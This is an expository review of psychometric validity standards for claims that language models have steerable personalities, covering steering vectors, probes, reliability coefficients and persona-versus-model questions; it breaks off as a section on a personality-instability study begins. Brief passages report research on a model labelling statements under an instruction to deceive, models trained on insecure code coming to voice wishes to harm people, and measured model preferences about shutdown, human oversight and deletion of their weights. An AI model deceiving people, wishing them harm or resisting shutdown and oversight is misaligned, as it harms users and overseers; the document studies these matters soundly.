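# Construct validity standards for claims that language models have steerable personalities

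## What personality steering is and what construct validity means

Personality steering means deliberately changing how a language model comes across in its text, for instance making it seem more outgoing or less anxious. Researchers do this by writing instructions into the prompt, training the model further, or altering the numbers inside the model while it generates text. They measure the result with questionnaires that psychologists developed for people, or with a judge model, which is a second language model that grades the text. Psychologists evaluate measurements like these by their construct validity. A construct is a property, such as extraversion, that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from several things they can observe. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct it is named for.

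Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make a typical claim in *PERSONA*. They built a vector (a list of numbers) for the trait "outgoing", added it to a model's internal activity, and had GPT-4.1-mini grade the model's answers for outgoingness from 0 to 100. The unmodified model scored 45.4. Adding the vector raised the score to 85.0, doubling it gave 97.7, and subtracting it gave 23.2. These scores seem to support the summary "This vector makes the model more extraverted."

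The same numbers have other possible interpretations. The judge model may be responding to exclamation marks and cheerful greetings. The effect may appear on the test questions but vanish in a conversation about tax law. The vector may raise warmth and recklessness along with sociability, so that "extraverted" describes only the change somebody looked for. Or the model may talk like an extravert but make the same choices as before. Psychologists have spent seventy years developing ways to distinguish between such interpretations of human test results.

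### Traits, inventories and the Big Five

A trait is a lasting tendency that shows across situations and that individuals have to different degrees. *Personality Traits*, a Noba teaching module, illustrates each part of this definition. Someone who is talkative at home should tend to be talkative at work, and someone talkative at 30 should tend to be talkative at 40. People must also differ in the behaviour. Walking on two feet is not a trait, because nearly everyone does it.

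The standard description of human personality, the Big Five, has five dimensions: openness (curiosity about ideas and art), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward worry, anger and sadness). In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected almost 18,000 English dictionary words for describing people. Psychologists later reduced lists like this to a few dimensions using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which descriptions go together. Most people score near the middle of each dimension, so there is reason to distrust tests that sort people into types. A person's score on one dimension is also only weakly related to their scores on the others.

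Walter Mischel argued in 1968 that behaviour is much less consistent across situations than trait theory implies. For example, a child who cheats on tests may follow every rule in a game. His objection applies at least as strongly to language models, because one line of instructions can change their manner.

Psychologists usually measure traits with an inventory, a questionnaire in which respondents rate statements about themselves. One version uses 50 items from IPIP, a public-domain pool of such statements, with ten for each dimension. Respondents rate "Am the life of the party" from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). "Don't talk a lot" is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates a low level of the trait, so the scorer subtracts the answer from 6. The ten scores for each dimension add up to a total between 10 and 50.

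A team led by the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind used psychological testing methods to measure and influence the personality of 18 language models. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* calls the result the first scientifically validated personality test framework for chatbots, and "validated" is a strong claim in this field.

### Three ways to change a model's apparent personality

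The easiest way to steer a model's personality is with a prompt. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) took trait adjectives from a list of 104 pairs and put short strings of them into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The study then gave the model a 300-item inventory, with 60 items per dimension, to check that the scores had changed.

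Training can steer a model's personality by changing the model itself. *Persona Cartography* (2026) describes low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, each trained to amplify or suppress one Big Five trait. With an adapter in place, the prompt doesn't have to specify a personality.

A steering vector works during generation and leaves the weights alone. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, the activations, that represents the context so far. The list that passes from layer to layer is the residual stream. To steer the model, researchers add a fixed direction to that stream and let the remaining layers carry on from the altered state. When the direction stands for a character trait and comes from contrasting instructions, it is a persona vector. Feng and colleagues make theirs as follows:

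1. A strong language model writes five pairs of system prompts, one of each pair to bring the trait out and the other to suppress it. It also writes forty questions likely to evoke the trait and a grading rubric.
2. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, while the researchers record its residual-stream activations.
3. The researchers average the activations over the trait-expressing answers, do the same for the trait-suppressing answers, and subtract the second mean from the first. The difference is the vector v.
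4. When the model later generates text, they replace the activation h at one chosen layer with h' = h + αv. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the mean activation is (3, 1) under "be outgoing" and (1, 1) under "be solitary". The difference is v = (2, 0). Adding αv to a state of (0, 4) gives (2, 4) at α = 1 and (4, 4) at α = 2. The second entry doesn't change because its mean was the same under both instructions.

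*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) took the difference between a single pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) extended this to a whole dataset of contrasting pairs, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still uses that version because it is simpler and well supported. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) adds random vectors of the same length as v as a control, to show how much effect any push of that size would have.

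Subtraction cancels only what the two sets of answers have in common. If the outgoing answers were also longer or used more slang, v also reflects length and slang. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that, in general, the direction depends on which groups of examples the researcher contrasts, where in the text the activations come from, and how the researcher normalises them. Researchers name the vector after the instructions used to produce it, but those instructions don't establish that the name fits.

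### Reading a property and changing it

Researchers also use activations to detect a trait. They do this with a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to read a property from a model's activations without changing the model. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total means, for example, "outgoing".

*Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that information can be readable from a model's activations without having any causal connection to its output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what a truthfulness probe reads and what affects the model's answers. Their model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, labelled factual statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. They decomposed its activations into 16,384 features and ranked these twice, by how closely each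 aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The top of the two rankings overlapped by only about 12 percent. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. The study tested one truth probe in one model, so we can't infer from it how large the gap would be for extraversion.

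*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the reverse case, in which adding a vector made models perform a task even where the model's own output layer could not decode that task from the activations. The claim that we can read extraversion in a model therefore needs separate evidence from the claim that we can steer it.

### Reliability and construct validity

In a manual on selection tests, the California State Personnel Board defines reliability as the consistency of measurements when someone repeats the testing procedure. Numerically, it is the share of the differences between scores that recurs on repetition. A test needs some reliability to be useful, but a perfectly reliable test can still measure the wrong thing.

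Suppose three models answer the items of the 50-item IPIP inventory regardless of their content. The first answers 5 to every item, the second 3 and the third 1. The scale for emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, has two forward-keyed items and eight reverse-keyed ones. The first model therefore scores 2 × 5 + 8 × 1 = 18, the second 30, and the third 2 × 1 + 8 × 5 = 42. A tester would conclude that the first model is anxious, the second average and the third calm. The scores would be the same on every retest, so reliability would be perfect, even though the differences between the models have nothing to do with emotional stability.

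Tests for humans have had the same problem. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which set out the idea of construct validity, cites a test of data interpretation whose scores depended heavily on a tendency to answer "probably true" instead of "certainly true", regardless of the item.

### The network around a construct

Some tests can be checked against a direct measure of what they are meant to assess. An employer, for example, can compare scores on a typing test with typing on the job. Cronbach and Meehl considered constructs that have no such measure, such as anxiety or extraversion. They argued that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs, and they called the system of these laws a nomological network, from a Greek root that Trochim translates as "lawful" in *The Nomological Network*. The laws may connect the construct to observations,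 to other constructs, or observations to each other. The network may be sketchy, but at least some of its laws must involve things one can observe.

Their example is a test, X, that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. Using X to predict sweating requires no interpretation of what X measures. Once someone says that X measures proneness to anxiety, other evidence becomes relevant, because X might instead measure academic ambition. X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and patients with anxiety score higher on it than people without a diagnosis. If X measured ambition, one would also expect it to correlate with social class and vocational aims, but it has almost no correlation with either. These near-zero correlations matter as much as the strong ones because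 they rule out the ambition interpretation.

Construct validity is a matter of degree. Squaring the correlation between two measures gives the share of variance they have in common. If a creativity test correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, which creativity by definition excludes, then at least 16 percent of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that calls for creativity, a tentative estimate is that at least roughly 36 percent is relevant. The relevant share would then lie between 36 and 84 percent, a wide range that Cronbach and Meehl expected further studies to narrow.

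When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment, and the failure alone does not show which one. An investigator who then changes the theory has to test the new version on fresh data.

In their 1955 paper, Cronbach and Meehl recommend retesting people after an experimental intervention, and they note that the result can count for or against the test. If a passing influence changes the scores a lot, the scores are a poor guide to how the person typically behaves. They also discuss coaching, which supports the test if it improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, but counts against it if it improves only the score. A steering vector is also an intervention, so a large rise in the judge's score could mean that the vector changed the trait or that the score is easy to shift. The score alone isn't enough to determine which.

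### Five kinds of evidence

Test developers now work under the 2014 edition of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) wrote it together with the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). They had human test takers in mind, so applying it to a language model requires some adaptation. A revision may cover AI in more detail, since respondents wanted it to address machine learning and automation, among other topics, according to *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* (2025).

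AERA, APA and NCME treat validity as a single judgement that draws on five kinds of evidence. One is test content, which concerns whether the questions cover the whole construct. Extraversion includes assertiveness and excitement-seeking as well as sociability, so a test that asked only about sociability would leave much of it out.

Evidence on response processes concerns how respondents produce answers and how graders score them. A respondent who picks 5 regardless of the item undermines validity. So does a grader who applies the wrong criteria, as when handwriting affects the mark for an essay's content or a judge model gives higher scores for exclamation marks.

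Internal structure concerns whether the items relate to each other as the theory predicts. If extraversion is one dimension, a model's answers to the extraversion items should rise and fall together across personas.

The fourth kind of evidence, relations to other variables, covers most of Cronbach and Meehl's network. Convergent evidence shows that different measures of one trait agree, and discriminant evidence shows that measures of different traits agree less. Psychologists often present both in a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Criterion evidence shows that a score predicts something outside the test, such as choices in a task. Feng and colleagues offer some convergent evidence. They turned a 44-item Big Five inventory into scenarios and found that for most traits the scores rose almost in proportion to α. But GPT-4.1-mini graded the scenarios too, so a quirk of that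 judge could produce both results. They also report checking the judge against human experts and other judge models, which is the right way to address this problem.

The last consideration is the consequences of using a test, which bear on validity only when a flaw in the measurement causes them. For example, a helpline might choose a model for its high agreeableness score, and the model might then harm callers by flattering them. That harm is evidence against the test if the test counted flattery as agreeableness, but not if the score was accurate and the helpline chose the wrong trait.

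Strong evidence of one kind does not make up for a gap in another. All five kinds apply to an interpretation of a score for a particular use, not to a test in general. Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." An evaluator therefore has to start by writing down what the score is inferred to mean and whose score it is.

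## Stating the claim and deciding who the respondent is

"This model has a steerable personality" can mean at least five things. Each needs its own evidence, so it helps to list each one with the observation that would prove it wrong.

| What the phrase may mean | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The intervention changes a test score | The score changes no more than it does between two runs without the intervention |
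| It changes the named trait in particular | Scores for other traits change just as much, or a second measure of the same trait stays put |
| It changes conduct outside the test | The model makes the same choices as before in tasks where the trait should matter |
| The model has a stable standing on the trait when nobody intervenes | Its position relative to other models shifts when someone rewords the questions or repeats the test |
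| The dimension is the same one that humans have | Answers that go together in people do not go together in the model, or the score predicts different things |

A score can change while the other four claims are false. Suppose a vector only makes a model prefer the answer 1. On the IPIP scale for emotional stability, where most items are reverse-keyed, a model that used to answer 3 to every item goes from 30 to 42 on every run. But the vector also shifts any other scale with unequal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items, so the effect isn't specific to emotional stability. The vector has no effect in a conversation, where nobody offers numbered options. The original 30 came from choosing the middle option, so it isn't evidence of how calm the model was. And the steered model now rejects both "Am relaxed most of the time" and "Get stressed out easily", which people seldom do.

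Real cases usually fail in fewer places. A good actor told to play an extravert will talk and behave like one for as long as the play lasts. The instruction changes the actor's behavior, perhaps only on the trait it names, but the audience learns nothing about how outgoing the actor is at home.

### Why a score needs a population

With human respondents it is usually obvious who the individuals are. With language models an evaluator has at least three options. The individuals can be different models, different characters that one model plays because a prompt describes them, or repeated runs of one model under one prompt. The choice matters because reliability is a share of the differences between individuals:

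reliability = B / (B + E)

Reliability is B/(B + E), where B is the variance of the lasting differences between individuals and E is the error variance. Suppose E is 4 on some extraversion scale. If the individuals are 200 personas ranging from hermits to party hosts, B might be 36, and reliability is 36/40 = .90. If they are ten models with no persona, B might be only 4, and reliability is .50. If they are repeated runs of one model under one prompt, there are no lasting differences, so B and reliability are both 0. The test and the error variance are the same in all three cases. Factor analysis also depends on which individuals are tested, because it starts from correlations between items, and two items can correlate only across individuals who differ.

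*The Personality Trap* (2026) contains a real example, using a short questionnaire in the tradition of the psychologist Hans Eysenck. For Llama 3.1 70B, the neuroticism scale had a reliability of .91 in a baseline population of personas but .27 in a population built to be highly neurotic, probably because uniformly neurotic personas leave few differences for the scale to detect. The drop was smaller for GPT-4 (.94 to .71) and minimal for Llama 3.2 3B (.87 to .86).

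High reliability across personas does not show that the model itself is stable. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), a model answered questionnaire items as 200 personas on three occasions. The intraclass correlation, which measures how closely repeated scores for the same individual agree, was about .95. The Korean prompt began, in translation, "You are the person below." So the model portrayed each of the 200 people in much the same way every time. Every answer was given in response to a persona description, so the result does not measure the model's own traits.

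Researchers sometimes write personality differences into the prompt themselves. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) gave each persona a high, medium or low level of every Big Five trait to make the responses as varied as possible. That suited the study's purpose of relating questionnaire scores to language. It would be a poor basis for concluding that the model has five personality dimensions, because the prompt had already supplied them.

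### What Serapio-García and colleagues measured

The most thorough validation so far is *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), a Cambridge and Google DeepMind study of 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Its result depends on the choice of respondent. The researchers needed respondents who differed from each other, so each prompt told the model to match one of 50 short biographies from a dialogue dataset. One biography includes the lines "My favorite food is mushroom ravioli. I've never met my father." They combined the biographies with five introductory phrases, such as "Thinking about the statement", and five wordings of the response scale, which made 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 simulated respondents for every model.

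Each simulated respondent rated 419 items from the 300-item IPIP-NEO, the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI), and 11 scales for related matters such as aggression and creativity. The model saw one item at a time, so it could not make its answers consistent by looking back at earlier ones.

The next table gives results for five of the models. Cronbach's alpha is a reliability coefficient that rises when the items of a scale vary together. The table shows its range across the five IPIP-NEO scales. The convergent correlation is the average correlation between the two inventories' scales for the same trait. The last column shows how far the convergent correlation exceeds the average correlation between scales for different traits, ignoring sign. Serapio-García and colleagues required a convergent correlation of at least .60 and a margin of at least .40.

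| Model | Cronbach's alpha | Convergent correlation | Margin over other traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (no instruction tuning) | −.55 to .67 | .05 | −.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | .75 to .93 | .69 | .23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .88 to .95 | .84 | .28 |
| GPT-4o | .95 to .97 | .90 | .48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .95 to .98 | .90 | .51 |

Models without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, failed throughout. Larger tuned models generally did better than smaller ones. Only five of the 18 models met the standard for the margin, which was the hardest to meet. Even GPT-4o's figures imply an average correlation of about .90 − .48 = .42 between scales for different traits. In people, the five traits are only weakly correlated, so GPT-4o's personas may have differed partly in something general, such as how pleasant the described person sounded.

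For criterion evidence, the researchers checked whether the scores related to other scales as they do in people. In the larger tuned models they mostly did; for example, Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated .74 with valuing achievement. But the other scales were also questionnaires, answered by the same model under the same biography. To address this weakness, the researchers had four models write social media posts, which separate software rated for personality. Test scores and ratings of the posts correlated .67 on average, compared with .38 in an earlier study of people.

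That comparison is uneven because the posts came from prompts that set traits anywhere from extremely low to extremely high, whereas most people are near the middle. A wider spread raises a correlation even when the test is no better. The same trait descriptions also produced both the test answers and the posts.

Those prompts came from the shaping experiment, the part of the study that concerns steering. The researchers described each trait at nine levels by attaching qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely" to adjectives such as "silent" and "talkative". In eleven of twelve models, the requested level and the IPIP-NEO score had an average rank correlation of at least .80. Between the lowest and highest levels, Flan-PaLM 540B's median score changed by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4, compared with 0.78 for Mistral 7B Instruct. Scores for traits the prompt didn't target stayed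 fairly steady, although conscientiousness and neuroticism changed more than the others.

Control was weaker when a prompt set all five traits at once. Flan-PaLM 8B's median agreeableness rose from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt set only that trait, but only from 2.88 to 3.52 when it set all five.

These results are strong evidence that a prompt can move a score, and fairly good evidence that it moves the intended trait more than others. But the researchers matched their adjectives to the 30 narrower facets that the IPIP-NEO measures, so the prompt described, in different words, what the test items covered.

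The first experiment supports a narrower conclusion than "language models have personalities". It shows that a large instruction-tuned model, given a few facts about a person, answers hundreds of separate questions as one coherent person would. Base models couldn't do this. But the differences between respondents came from the biographies and the wordings, and the appendix describing them is titled "Simulating Population Variance Through Prompting". The 1,250 respondents are 50 biographies, each presented in 25 wordings. The researchers judged that this variation was not random enough for conventional factor analysis, and they ran one only as an exploratory check.

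The BFI and the IPIP-NEO gave closely matching results when used to compare the agreeableness of one model's personas, but not when the individuals being compared were the models themselves. Median agreeableness on the BFI rose from 3.33 to 3.67 to 3.89 across the three sizes of Flan-PaLM, while the IPIP-NEO showed no noticeable rise. Three models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Later work has sometimes attributed more to the study than it tested. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* cites it as having demonstrated "stable and interpretable personality profiles", while *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title. The study did not test whether a model without a biography keeps the same profile. The version of the study published in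 Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, uses more cautious wording in its abstract, which states that the style in which models respond "can mimic different human personality traits".

### Whether steering shows that a trait causes the score

For Cronbach and Meehl, the evidence for a construct is its place in a network of laws, and much of that evidence consists of correlations. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a simpler view in *The Concept of Validity*, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and makes the mercury rise, whatever else temperature correlates with. McCullough (2017) points out in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think*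 that no device can measure an attribute that doesn't exist.

The two accounts also differ on what validity is a property of. In *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, Hood (2009) explains that Borsboom and his co-authors treat it as a property of the instrument, while Samuel Messick treats it as a property of the inferences people draw from scores. The professional standards for testing adopt Messick's view. An evaluator can use both accounts. The inferential account requires evaluators to state what they want to conclude, and the causal account rules out conclusions that rest only on a favorable pattern of correlations.

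Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to study the processes through which an attribute affects test scores. In humans those processes are mostly inaccessible, but in a language model researchers can change the activations and see how the answers change. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* uses similar causal language, describing patterns of activity in a model that "control its character traits". Steering may not provide exactly the evidence that the causal account requires, though it appears to.

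Steering a model with a vector provides part of the evidence that a personality test is valid. The causal account of validity requires the trait to change the score, but a vector may change the score without acting through the trait. For example, it may raise the score by making the model choose higher numbers.

A vector may also change several things at once. *Constructed measures and causal inference* argues that the reality behind a psychosocial measure generally has several causally relevant parts, even when the measure yields one number. The same seems true of persona vectors. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions that a vector for "evil" breaks down into finer components, including psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. If a vector for extraversion also combines several components, a higher extraversion score does not show which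 of them raised it.

*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), which the same three psychologists published a year before their paper on validity, raises a further difficulty. Trait models describe differences between people, and it doesn't follow that the same dimension operates inside any one person. Einstein would score higher on an intelligence test than a less intelligent man, but we can infer nothing from that about what produced Einstein's answers. With height, by contrast, a change within one person is equivalent to a difference between two people, since Einstein in platform shoes can reach the upper shelves just as a taller person could. The psychologists argue that someone has to demonstrate this equivalence for psychological traits.

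Researchers can test whether steering changed a model's trait, and not only its score, by comparing it with a model that already had the target score. Suppose model A scores 2.5 for extraversion, model B scores 4.0, and a steering vector raises A's score to 4.0. If the vector changed whatever makes B differ from A, A should now resemble B on everything else that depends on extraversion, such as a second inventory or how often it opens a new topic. If A matches B only on the inventory that the researchers used to tune the vector, they have changed its score without giving it the trait. The comparison also requires independent evidence that B's 4.0 reflects extraversion.

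### The character and the model that plays it

All of this assumes that a model can have a personality. Marks and colleagues think a personality more plausibly belongs to the character the model plays. On their account, a language model learns to simulate a huge range of characters during its initial training, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users talk to. They argue that it makes sense to attribute traits to the Assistant, but that this does not justify attributing them to the underlying model, just as a novelist who writes a timid character need not be timid.

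Part of the evidence comes from training. Models trained to write insecure code can start expressing a wish to harm people. This is easier to explain if the model infers what sort of character would write such code than if training adjusts separate habits.

Others hold stronger or different versions of this view. *Mask or Mind?* (Berger and Dung, 2026) discusses Murray Shanahan and co-authors' position that a chatbot's behaviour is "role play all the way down". In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the entity we talk to is tied to the memory of a particular conversation.

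If characters have the traits, the 50 biographies in Serapio-García and colleagues' study represent 50 respondents, and a steering vector either alters a character or replaces it with another. If each conversation is its own individual, giving the test again in a new conversation isn't a retest, because a different individual would be answering.

However, a character also depends on which model plays it. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran a simulated social network in which five models took turns playing the same personas. They could identify the model that wrote a text from word use alone 92 percent of the time, and the persona 33 percent of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, since there were far fewer models than personas to choose from. Stronger evidence comes from networks that mixed four models,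 where the model accounted for 31.7 percent of the variance in how many comments an agent's posts received, and the persona for 5.6 percent.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) found that four role-play personas in a Gemma model kept a substantial core of the features associated with the Assistant, while characters in stories did not. So something carries over from role to role, but it may only be a style of writing. Someone who favours the character view can also answer that the Assistant character is still present during the role-play.

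Evidence may not yet be able to decide the matter. Berger and Dung argue that role play is inherently hard to tell apart from the real thing, and that role-play theories are often ambiguous about what they predict. Marks and colleagues themselves leave open how much of a model's behaviour the character explains.

An evaluator can make progress without an answer, as long as the claim names its respondent. For a claim about the default character, the respondent is the Assistant with no persona in the prompt. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) locates this character among 275 others by computing a vector for each role in three models. Marks and colleagues, summarizing this research, report that the Assistant is close to helpful, professional human types, but that emotional conversations can make a model drift away from the Assistant character. Anyone who claims that the default character is stable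 therefore has to test it in long and emotional conversations as well as in a new one.

A claim about the model itself requires testing every model in every role. Suppose models A and B each answer an extraversion test as a librarian and as a nightclub host. A scores 2.0 and 4.0, and B scores 2.6 and 4.6. Both models score 2 points higher as the host, and B scores 0.6 higher than A in both roles. If that gap persisted over many roles, it would be evidence of a difference between the models themselves. But if B scored 2.6 and 3.4, it would be more extraverted than A as a librarian and less extraverted as a host. Both models would average 3.0, so neither would be more extraverted overall.

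## Checking that scores repeat across runs, wordings and conversations

A score has to repeat before anyone can interpret it. With a language model, repeating a test can mean running the same prompt again, rewording it, or asking the same questions later in a conversation. A score can stay about the same in one of these checks and change a lot in another.

### What the two standard coefficients detect

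Classical test theory, psychology's basic model of measurement error, treats an observed score X as the sum of two parts:

X = T + E

T, the true score, is the average that an individual would get over endless repetitions of the test. E is how far the score on one occasion departs from that average. "True" here means only repeatable, so if a model always rates itself one point too high, that point is part of T. Reliability is var(T)/var(X), which is the ratio B/(B + E) from the previous section in different notation.

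Nobody can observe T directly, so psychologists estimate the ratio. One way is to give the same test twice and correlate the scores:

r = cov(X₁, X₂) / (sd(X₁) × sd(X₂))

The correlation between scores from two occasions equals the reliability if the errors on each occasion are independent and equally large. *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories* found correlations of .69 to .77 after five to six weeks for the Chinese BFI, and cites .80 to .90 over three months for the English version.

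A retest correlation doesn't detect a change that all individuals share. Suppose four models score 2, 3, 3 and 4 on extraversion, and a month later they score 3, 4, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1, although every model has gained a point. The correlation also doesn't show how much the scores depend on anything that stayed the same in both sessions, such as the wording of the instructions.

Cronbach's alpha needs only one session. It compares the variances of the k separate items with the variance of their total:

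α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σ var(item) / var(total))

If four items each have a variance of 1 and vary independently, their total has a variance of 4 and alpha is 0. If every pair instead correlates .50, the total has a variance of 10 and alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/10) = .80. *The Big Five Personality Traits as Predictors of Negative Emotional States* gives human alphas of .79 to .87 for the five BFI scales.

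Alpha cannot detect change between sessions, so a high alpha doesn't guarantee stable scores. It also doesn't show why the items vary together, and a habit of agreeing can inflate it. Alpha depends on the number of items too, so a short scale can have a low alpha even when its scores are stable. *Becoming as Open‐Minded and Organized as My Classmates* used a ten-item version of the BFI with an extra agreeableness item. The scales' split-half reliabilities, which are based on the correlation between two halves of a scale, were only .33 to .62, although earlier research had found the questionnaire's retest reliability sufficient.

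### Why repeated runs of one prompt look stable

At a temperature of 0, a model always picks its most probable next word, so the same prompt gives nearly the same answer every time. Even with random sampling, questionnaire answers often vary very little. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in an eating disorder questionnaire in 50 separate conversations. For 30 percent of the combinations of item and condition, all 50 scores were the same. But the simulated patients scored higher than the published values for the real cases, and in four of five models the scores rose further over nine neutral exchanges.

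*PTCBENCH* (2026) gave models and agent systems a personality test five times under neutral conditions, found minimal variance, and concluded that they have a stable baseline. It then placed them in different locations. For AutoGen, a framework for building agents, conscientiousness fell by nearly 20 points in several locations. For CAMEL, another such framework, extraversion and conscientiousness fell by about 4 to 6 points. The five trials therefore showed only that the scores repeat under one neutral prompt.

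### Separating models, prompts and runs

Generalizability theory, developed by Cronbach and colleagues, separates several sources of measurement error at once. An evaluator can apply it by giving several models the same k prompts and running each prompt n times per model. Three variances are then relevant. The first, σ²m, is the variance of the lasting differences between models. The second, σ²mp, is the model-by-prompt interaction, which is large when different prompts rank the models differently. The third, σ²e, is the residual variance between runs of the same model under the same prompt.

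reliability = σ²m / (σ²m + σ²mp/k + σ²e/(kn))

More runs reduce only the last term, while more prompts reduce the last two. Suppose the three variances are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40.

| Prompts (k) | Runs of each (n) | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.40) | .14 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.04) | .29 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02 + 0.04) | .63 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02 + 0.013) | .75 |
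| 20 | 3 | 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01 + 0.007) | .86 |

Ten runs of one prompt and one run each of ten prompts take the same number of model calls, but the second design is more than twice as reliable. With a single prompt, reliability cannot exceed 0.10/0.30 = .33, no matter how many runs are added.

An evaluator who used only one prompt might never notice the problem. If she ran it in two sets of ten and correlated the models' average scores across the sets, she would get (0.10 + 0.20) / (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.04) = .88. The interaction between model and prompt is the same in both sets, so it looks like a lasting difference between models. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) describes the same inflation in essay grading, where treating the essay task as fixed makes agreement between raters look better.

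To estimate the variances, the evaluator runs an analysis of variance on the table of models, prompts and runs. It yields a mean square (MS) for each source of variation:

σ²e = MS(runs), σ²mp = (MS(interaction) − MS(runs)) / n, σ²m = (MS(models) − MS(interaction)) / (kn)

A variance estimate can be negative when the data are sparse, and analysts set it to zero, as in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026). With only one run per prompt, analysts can't separate the interaction from the residual.

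The formula compares models with each other, so a prompt that raises every model's score equally doesn't affect the result. A claim about a model's level, such as that it scores 4.2, needs the stricter index of dependability, which adds the variance between prompts divided by the number of prompts, σ²p/k, to the denominator. If σ²p is 0.30 in the example, ten prompts run once each give .53 instead of .63.

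Hung (2026) applied this method to preferences in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*. He asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, in five prompt formats, five times each. Three models gave too few usable answers, so the analysis covered five. For attitudes to human oversight, the variance was 0.154 between models, 0.047 for the interaction and 0.223 for the residual, which gives a coefficient of 0.154 / (0.154 + 0.047/5 + 0.223/25) = .89. For the deletion of a model's weights, the interaction variance was 0.683 and the estimated variance between models was zero.

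For a model's whole profile of preferences, the coefficient was .35. Hung calculated that using ten repeats instead of five would raise it to .38, while using ten formats instead of five would raise it to .52. Reaching .80 would take about 38 formats. His formats ranged from choosing between two outcomes to naming an exchange rate between them. These differ more than rewordings of a questionnaire do, so personality scores may need fewer. But two of his formats correlated at .99, and such near-duplicates shouldn't count as separate prompts.

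These coefficients are uncertain when there are few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used the method on safety benchmarks with five models and obtained a coefficient of .25, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to .88. This interval is too wide to show whether the measure is useless or very good.

In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a prompt affect personality scores. They gave five personas to 13 small models with up to 14 billion parameters, and wrote five equivalent versions each of the persona text, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the option labels (for instance, 1 to 5, I to V, or A to E). On the BFI, switching between two equivalent prompts shifted a model's distribution of answers by an average of 0.50 to 1.05 steps on the five-point scale, depending on the model.

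In most models, changing the instruction or the option labels shifted answers more than rewording the persona or the item did. For many items, these irrelevant changes explained more of the variation in answers than the choice of persona did, even in the 14-billion-parameter models. One of the smallest models, Llama-3.2-1B, hardly reacted to some parts of the prompt, but only because it failed to process them. The results may not carry over to large models.

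### The AAAI study of persistent instability

In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (2025), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues collected more than two million responses to personality questionnaires. They published a revised version in 2026 at AAAI, a major AI conference. The results below come from that version unless noted. The number of models is given as 25 in the abstract, but the methods section lists 29. The largest model of known size has 671 billion parameters. Most comparisons use 23 of the models, only four of which have more than 50 billion parameters.

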